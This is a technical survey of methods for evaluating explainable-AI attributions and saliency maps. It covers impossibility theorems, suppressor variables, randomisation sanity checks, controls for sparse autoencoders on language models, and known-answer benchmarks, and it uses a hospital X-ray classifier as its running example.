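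The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has the same definition as above, except that the baseline can be a collection of inputs, in which case f(x′) becomes the average of f over them. Here, a method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

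The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to know whether the model behaves in way A or way B when one feature changes slightly. The theorem states that, for any decision rule the user applies, the guaranteed rate of detecting B can't exceed the worst rate of false alarms when A is true, so no rule can be guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin.

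The one-input case shows why. With the baseline 0 and the input 2, completeness forces the attribution to be f(2) − f(0). Consider three models that all output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

- f(x) = x/2, which is still rising at x = 2.
- f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat there.
- A function that climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then descends in a straight line, so it is falling at x = 2.

All three get an attribution of 1, so the user can't tell from the attribution whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

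Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, such as income on a loan application, to get a better result. The other is identifying spurious features, which means checking whether the output responds to something it should ignore. Their example is a watermark on an X-ray, much like the hospital mark.

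The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. They proved that, for a simple family of one-input polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and half of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and found the right answers by moving single features up and down. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Each image feature was one pixel, whereas people read a heatmap by its regions, so the image result is weaker evidence about heatmaps than it seems.

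### What escapes the theorem

This limit does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not apply to the plain gradient if the question concerns a sufficiently small change, since the gradient measures exactly that. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different theorem that suggests another solution. Ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, but attributions to whole groups of features can succeed.

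The most general escape is to skip the attribution and query the model. To find out whether a watermark affects the score, a tester can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and see whether the output moves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit L on how steeply the output can change. For one feature that varies over a range δ, and an effect of at least ε, the test never gives a false alarm, and n queries detect the effect with probability

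1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a detection rate of 92% after five queries. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A tester who already suspects a particular mark can avoid most of these queries by pasting the whole mark onto clean films, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tag.

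### Suppressor variables

A correct account of what a model depends on can still mislead the reader. Suppose that infection brightens a patch of lung by an amount s, and that the scanner brightens the whole film by an unrelated amount d. The model receives the brightness of the lung patch, x₁ = s + d, and the brightness of an empty corner, x₂ = d, and must predict s. The perfect model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂, which cancels d and returns exactly s.

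For a patient with s = 2 and d = 3, the inputs are 5 and 3 and the output is 2. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so gradient times input gives attributions of 5 and −3, which add up to 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same attributions. The corner gets a large attribution, although its brightness alone carries no information about infection. If the scanner had added 30 instead of 3, the output would still be 2, but the attributions would be 32 and −30.

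The example, with the same inputs and model, comes from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the medical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

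The effect also occurs when the noise cancels only partly. Haufe and colleagues analyse an example where the target is +1 or −1, x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weight of x₂ is slightly larger in absolute value than that of x₁. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how popular methods behave on a two-input problem of this kind. Most gave the suppressor some importance, and Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among those that did.

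In the scanner example, the model is perfect and the attribution is faithful, since changing x₂ alone does change the output. The error occurs when a radiologist sees the highlighted corner and concludes that the model treats it as a sign of disease. A map that highlights the hospital mark is therefore not always the true warning it seemed to be earlier, even when the model does use the mark. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attributions alone are not enough to distinguish a model that filters out a watermark from one that uses it as a shortcut.

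The choice of query also matters here. If a tester brightens only the corner, from 3 to 4, the output falls from 2 to 1, and the model appears to use the corner as a shortcut. If the technician rescans the patient at a brighter setting, both inputs rise together and the output stays at 2. A model that relied on the corner to predict disease would change its answer on the second scan.

### The call for formal definitions

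Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers have been inventing algorithms without stating what problem each one solves. They consider the axioms useful sanity checks, but not a definition of a correct explanation. They want developers to establish what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Only then would developers improve secondary qualities such as robustness, which XAIHealth tests first.

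They offer the statistical association property as an example of a formal requirement. A method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when that feature, taken alone, is statistically associated with the target. The activation pattern, one alternative they recommend for linear models, behaves this way in the scanner example. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give its formula as the covariance of an input with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. This gives 1 for the lung patch and 0 for the corner.

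The requirement has a drawback because, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out, variables can carry information together that none of them carries alone. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, so a method with the property would have to give both coins zero, although together they determine the target. The property therefore suits a user who wants to know which single features are associated with a disease, but not one looking for interactions.

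Other objections apply to the call without replying to it directly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) had already argued that the right form of SHAP depends on the application. One form describes how the model responds to its inputs, while the other accounts for how the inputs vary together in the data. If s and d in the scanner example are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, the second form gives attributions of 2.25 and −0.25 instead of 5 and −3. The corner's share is much smaller but not zero, so choosing between the existing forms does not remove the problem.

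A practitioner's essay, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, objects to "explainability perfectionism". It argues that a scenario in which a method misleads does not show that the method does more harm than good, and it reassures readers that SHAP values for a linear model simply reflect its coefficients. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the scanner model is linear and its coefficients themselves mislead the radiologist.

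Moshkovitz and colleagues also call for foundations. They argue that theory could follow practice in deep learning because rising accuracy gave a clear signal of progress, and that explanation research has no such signal. They used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three major conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined an objective.

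### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Recent theorems state more precisely when an explanation supports a conclusion. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who knows what kind of function the model is and has seen one prediction. The paper calls an explanation informative if it can narrow down the model's possible predictions on other data.

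For tabular data, gradients are provably uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function could bend sharply just beside the input. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of bounded depth. In the uninformative cases, collecting more explanations does not help, as long as their number is finite.

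This standard is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty, and a trained model is unlikely to be the worst-case function in its class. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging. They recommend reporting a bound on the model's complexity along with the explanation.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines how feature rankings change when a model is retrained. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one trained model may rely more on the first and the next more on the second. A ranking that follows each model must then reverse, and a ranking that stays fixed must contradict one of the models or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues proved this with the proof checker Lean and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over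 at least 25 models and accepting ties. The theorem means that a ranking that changes after retraining is not in itself evidence against the explanation method.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a team can safely drop a feature whose average SHAP value is small, provided that the team computes the values on an artificial version of the data in which the features vary independently. A small average over the ordinary data does not give the same guarantee.

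### Using proofs in the machine-centred phase

Proofs help most when a team is deciding which machine-centred tests to run. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a mark on its films affects its classifier. The impossibility theorem shows that SHAP values alone cannot answer this, so the hospital can spend its budget on testing the classifier with altered films instead.

Some axioms also provide checks that software can run on the real model. Integrated Gradients is exact in theory, but software approximates it by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. With five equally spaced points on the earlier function (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. The shortfall of 0.2 shows that the team needs more points. Passing the check shows only that the arithmetic is right, since the method that splits the total equally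 would also pass.

A proof can't establish that a particular network meets its assumptions. Few teams know how steeply their classifier's output can change, and no theorem here establishes how often the worst cases occur among networks trained on chest X-rays. Measuring how often a method fails on realistic models takes experiments in which the tester already knows what the model relies on. A proof that refers only to the model and the explanation also can't show whether a highlighted feature is a suppressor, because x₁ − x₂ is the same function whether x₂ carries noise or evidence of disease. To determine that, the team also has to know how the data arose.

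## Tests that scramble the model

A tester can destroy what a network has learned and check whether the explanation changes, even without knowing what the network relies on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on this idea. Researchers have since disputed, repaired and reused them.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test randomises the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The tester computes a saliency map for an image, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then computes the map again for the same image and compares the two. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well and repeats the comparison, continuing until the whole network is random. In a variant, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

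In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels at random and trains a new network of the same design until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95% accuracy on the training images, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If shuffling the diagnoses for a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, for example, the maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

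They randomised Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They also ran the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Three measures compared the maps:

- Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels by importance. They computed it once with the signs of the attributions and once without.
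- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps window by window.
- A third measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Identical maps score 1, and two maps of random noise score close to 0.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and Grad-CAM maps changed too. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when the weights were random. The method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also stayed the same. In a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a completely random network. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that outlines objects without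 using any model. After label shuffling, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. The method's last step multiplies the gradients by each pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black, black pixels get zero, so the shape of a white digit shows up in the map even when the gradients are random. This kept the rank correlation high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

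Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. Its maps for Inception v3, when compared using SSIM, stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that leaving the multiplication out of Integrated Gradients reduced the SSIM between the original and scrambled maps by almost half. They then repeated the weight test on BERT, a language network they had trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews. This time the explanations became dissimilar with or without the multiplication. A language network represents each word by many numbers, and the software adds up their attributions, so positive and negative values tend to cancel. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a method's result on photographs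 will hold for a hospital's written reports.

### What failing and passing mean

If, for every image, an explanation method draws the same map for a trained network as for every scrambled copy of it, the map doesn't depend on what the network learned, so a reader can't use it to find out what that was. A program that draws the same lung-shaped glow on every X-ray would pass XAIHealth's robustness test but fail this scrambling test.

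A method can pass this test without explaining the network correctly. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and highlight whatever patch comes out. Its map would change completely when the weights changed, so it would pass, but the patch would have nothing to do with how the network reached its output. A program that computed a faithful map and then inverted it would also pass.

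Even a rejection depends on the assumptions that the scrambled network responds to the image differently from the original and that a faithful map of it would therefore look different. Critics have found cases where one or the other is false.

### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. A faithful method could then produce similar maps for both networks.

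They designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. It highlighted the digit for the network that named digits, the added shape for the network that identified shapes, and the espresso when the espresso determined the label.

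These results refute the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. However, the evidence is mainly example maps, and it does not show that the method is informative on ordinary pictures, where its map still looks much the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too easy to distinguish between the methods in common use, because the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass it on the new tasks.

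### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction between two tests. The weight test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They ran a perturbation test, blurring the regions that each method had ranked highest and measuring how far the network's score fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than both gradient methods.

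One cause is the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and C₂ = 0.0009, the term is about 0.009, so SSIM is close to zero and the noise appears to pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

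Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. Suppose the network is f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the lower layers and g is the upper layers. If h does not respond to a pixel, no replacement for g can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the VGG-16 network and randomised the rest. The new maps still highlighted the outlines of a fish and a golf ball, but not the grass or the surface of a lake.

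Strong signals from the lower layers tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, a theorem in the paper implies that the weak group's contribution has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then barely change, so a method could only do better on the test by becoming less faithful.

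They conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Blurring has flaws too, but the argument about noise does not depend on it, so the conclusion is persuasive. The argument about surviving layers is weaker against the bone-age example, where every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's objection could still apply to that example, because an image of a hand on a dark background is much like an image of a digit.

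### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the weight test in two ways. Their Smooth version adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 maps before comparing them, which removes much of the noise in the maps. It also scrambles the network from the bottom up, so that the original lower layers no longer pass on their signals. Gradient methods did worse under this version, while the result for Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

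Their Efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attributions into bins by size and computes the entropy ξ, which is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has become random:

(ξ(e′) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map and e′ the map for the random network. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network has less to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

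This version ranks Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. It also correctly gives random maps lower scores than the original test does, although Grad-CAM and two other methods scored below random maps in some settings. None of the ten methods was best across all the networks and datasets.

The repairs help only a little. Hedström and colleagues ran a meta-evaluation that checked whether each test gives stable results under minor disturbances and different results under severe ones. A perfect test would score 1. One of the new versions came first in all 16 settings, but the best score anywhere was 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The Efficient version also misses some changes, because entropy doesn't depend on where the values are. If a map's highlight moved from the lung to the hospital mark without changing the values,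 the score would be zero, the same as if the map hadn't changed.

### Random language models

The same control has become important for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal terminology. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the automatic interpretability score.

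Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had entirely random weights, some kept the trained word representations, and some were the models as they stood before training. The automated interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest.

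A further control kept the trained model but replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh noise, so the same word never produced the same input twice. The scores fell to near chance, which suggests why the random models did well. A random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and a description of the feature will be accurate. Features in random models did tend to respond to only one or a few words at every depth, whereas those in trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers.

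Unlike Guided Backpropagation's explanations, which stayed the same after scrambling, the autoencoder features changed and only their average score stayed similar, so the problem is with the score. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they accept that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple things a random network does. A high score shows that a feature's description matches when the feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature in training or uses it.

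Other measures do separate trained from random models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, varying only the random starting point. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. When they used a random GPT-2, the reproducible share fell sharply, though automatic interpretability scores could remain high. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that the gap is also large for models trained on chess games, where researchers can check features against the board.

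The tester can also keep the language model intact and randomise the explanation method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by forcing each pattern in the dictionary to stay close to its random starting direction:

| Measure | Restricted autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
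| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restriction was fairly loose, because each pattern could turn by up to 37 degrees and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. When the patterns could not move at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues add that a more demanding editing test, on a known circuit inside a language model, distinguishes fixed random patterns from trained ones. The comparison is therefore evidence against particular scores, not against sparse autoencoders in general.

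Two papers apply such controls to their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, a later round of training on example answers. A random dictionary detected it just as well, so the paper keeps the claim that fine-tuning leaves a trace but no longer treats the trace as evidence about learned features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features directly from a language model's internal numbers. Its procedure found none of the 175 features it looked for in random versions of two models, and 11 in a random version of a third. This nearly clean result supports the claim that the features come from training, but not that the models use them as their names suggest.

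### Using the test in a phased evaluation

Randomisation belongs at the start of the machine-centred phase because it takes little work. The Efficient version needs only two maps per image, with no known answers or retraining. Shuffling the labels takes more work because it means training another network.

A hospital testing a heatmap method should randomise the whole classifier and confirm that its outputs have changed. It should keep the signs of the attributions where the method provides them, and include films on which the original and random networks ought to produce different maps. It also helps to run an edge detector through the same test to see what failure looks like, and a noise generator to see how high a useless map can score.

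The hospital also has to decide beforehand how much a map must change to pass. Adebayo and colleagues expected maps to differ substantially and rejected Guided Backpropagation. Hedström and colleagues counted any change as a pass, and every method they tested passed, including Guided Backpropagation.

If a method clearly fails on suitable images, researchers can drop it before any radiologist spends time on it. Among the methods that pass, a larger change in the explanation is no reason to prefer one over another, so the FDA researchers' framework is weakly justified where it compares methods by how they respond to scrambled layers. Passing also doesn't show that a method's explanations are correct, because the test doesn't establish what the original classifier relied on. A method can pass and still highlight the lung when the classifier uses the hospital mark.

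## Tests with known answers

To check whether a heatmap is right, a tester needs to know the correct explanation beforehand. In a known-answer test, the tester builds the data or the model so that it is clear which features the model relies on, runs the explanation method, and compares its output with those features.

### Building the case

One way to create a test with a known answer is to choose a rule, such as "answer yes if the picture contains a large box", and train a network on invented examples that follow it. Another is to apply LIME or SHAP to a transparent model, such as a short decision tree, as if it were opaque. A tester who wants realistic images can instead add a shortcut to the training data, for example by stamping a hospital mark on every X-ray that shows pneumonia and on no others.

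Planting a shortcut comes closest to the hospital's own problem. But even when the mark predicts the label perfectly, the network may go on using the lungs, and then a heatmap that highlights the lungs is correct. Before scoring any explanation, the tester therefore has to confirm that the predictions change when they add the mark to clean films and when they remove it from marked ones, a step that is easy to skip.

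Even researchers who alter the training data can draw too strong a conclusion from the result. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly, so they assumed that a correct attribution map would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. Since the network could classify images from either the background or the animal, a map that highlighted both might have been correct.

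Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by randomizing some of the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a mark that matches the resulting label. A network that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.8 and the network reaches 95% on new images, it must be using the mark, though it may be using the original features too. If r is 0.5, the original features carry no information about the label, and a nearly perfect network must rely almost entirely on the mark. Luck is an unlikely explanation even with only 20 test images, because random guessing would get 19 or more right about once in 50,000 attempts.

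A network can use the absence of a mark as well as its presence. If one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom, a bare top edge is good evidence for the second class. The correct region therefore includes every place where a mark could have appeared.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and one of five alterations, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69% there. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map of random numbers would have scored about 40%.

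### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had earlier compared a feature's importance to two networks, which avoided having to say exactly how important it was to either. They made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they deleted the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Greying out the scenes had the opposite effect. An attribution method should therefore give the object more weight when it explains the object network than when it explains the scene network.

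They then gradually varied the importance of a single object. In one training set, a dog appeared only in bamboo forests, so it was a useful clue. In others it appeared in more of the ten scenes, and in the last it appeared in all ten, so it no longer helped identify the scene. Deleting the dog from pictures of bamboo forests lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% in the first case and from 95% to 93% in the last. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed its decline in importance, while Guided Backpropagation outlined the dog throughout.

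Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained on such data could ignore the pasted object and use only the scene. That is possible, but the drop from 97% to 78% shows that this network did use the dog.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to an image left the network's output almost unchanged. Every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog's region much more weight than it had before the dog was added, in over 80% of images. But the plain gradient had done poorly in the comparison between networks, so the choice of method depends on which error matters more.

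### Rules that combine several objects

In these tests, the answer lies in one region of the image. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark called SMERF to test rules that involve several regions. Its images are black, 64 by 64 pixels, and contain up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Two of the seven rules depend on a single object, and the other five combine objects. Under one of these five, the letter decides the answer if the small box is present, and otherwise the large box does.

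Kim and colleagues grouped the images by the objects they contained and checked that the network was almost perfectly accurate on new images from every group. Some groups differ by only one object, so comparing them amounts to intervening on that object.

Kim and colleagues scored each map by the share of its attribution that fell on the objects the rule uses, and counted more than half as a success. Under the single-object rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did not. Scores fell when irrelevant objects were present, even though the rule was the same. Under the combined rules, a method succeeded on every group of images they scored in only one case, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation on one rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a reader could not tell from its maps which rule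 the network followed.

Some of this difficulty comes from the heatmap format itself. If the rule is "yes only when both boxes are present", a picture with one box gets "no" because the other is missing, and a heatmap has no good way to highlight a missing box.

### Transparent models

For a linear model, the tester usually ranks the features by the size of their coefficients. A decision tree seems to give a clearer answer, because anyone can follow an input's path and list the features on it. Researchers have compared LIME and SHAP with decision trees, regressions and naive Bayes classifiers (which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent). They find that each method does well on some types of model and badly on others.

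An explanation method may score low because the test is flawed. For example, suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂, the average inputs are 5 and 1, and a patient's inputs are 5 and 9. A test that ranks inputs by coefficient puts x₁ first. SHAP gives x₁ a value of 2 × (5 − 5) = 0 and x₂ a value of 9 − 1 = 8, so it ranks x₂ first. This correctly explains why the patient's score differs from the average, but the test would mark it wrong. The tester has to decide what question the explanation should answer before using the model to work out the true answer.

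### Checking axioms by experiment

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, build the known answer into the image and leave the trained network unchanged, whereas the designs so far build it into the model. They place two small patches on a background of random noise. Software adjusts the pixels of the first patch until it raises the score for some class a, and adjusts the second so that adding or removing it leaves that score unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. Under the earlier axiom on irrelevant features, the second patch should get no credit for class a.

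The test used 1,000 of these generated images and measured how much attribution each method gave to the patch with no effect, where 0 is ideal. Grad-CAM scored 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.534. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, scored 1.03, the worst of the nine methods. Exact Shapley values provably give zero attribution to a feature with no effect, but that guarantee did not hold for DeepSHAP, which people use in practice.

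The result for the plain gradient, 0.835, is harder to interpret. Khakzar and colleagues ensured that removing the whole patch has no effect, but a gradient measures the effect of small changes to the patch's pixels, and those might still change the score.

Another test used two patches that were each sufficient for the same output. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, tended to highlight only one of them, although it had the best score (0.047) on the patch with no effect. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both, but it had also highlighted the patch with no effect, so it probably succeeded here because it tends to highlight everything.

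### The 2026 framework

Artificial images have since become more elaborate. In 2024, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover built image sets whose labels come from measurable properties, such as the area of a region or how often a pattern appears. This labelling fixes how important each property is across the whole dataset, whereas a heatmap explains a single image.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026) takes the known answer from the trained model instead. It starts from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The true importance of a part is the model's score for the whole bird minus its score for the same bird without that part. The FunnyBirds training data include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not an unfamiliar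 input that might distort the model's score. This definition of importance also works for an inaccurate model, because it measures what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct.

They extended the design to black-and-white silhouettes, to time series that trace a bird's outline, and to tables with three features. The scores below measure how much each method's distribution of importance overlaps the true one, with 1 meaning a complete overlap. A dash means they did not test the method on that kind of data.

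| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

No method came close to the true answer on silhouettes or time series. The rankings are less informative. On silhouettes, LIME scored highest, at 0.932, on a second measure, which tests whether a map separates important places from random ones. The plain gradient scored 0.500, the level of guessing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP cut the image into patches that separate the bird from its background. These methods can therefore do well on this measure without identifying the right part of the bird.

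The plain gradient's near-perfect score on tables is largely due to how the test defined the correct answer. Each feature could take values in steps of 0.01, and its true importance was the change in the model's output when it fell by one step. That is almost the same as the gradient. Integrated Gradients instead measures the change from a baseline of zero. In the earlier one-input example, the one-step answer at x = 2 would be 0, but Integrated Gradients gives 1. The framework would mark this as an error, even though 1 is the correct change from the baseline.

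KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 may also overstate its weakness. The test treated each time step as a separate feature, in series of up to 1,251 steps, and used a reduced set of reference data to save computation.

### Planting faults on purpose

An explanation method could produce imperfect maps and still help an engineer find a fault. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2020 by planting faults in the training data, the model and the test images. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, then rated whether they would recommend each model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

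| Planted fault | What the maps showed | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds that predict the label | Most methods highlighted the background | Hesitated, with median ratings of 2 to 3 |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training images | Almost no difference between right and wrong labels | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Weights reset to random values | Little change for Guided Backpropagation and similar methods when the upper layers were reset | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
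| Test images unlike the training images | Maps that looked much like those from a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

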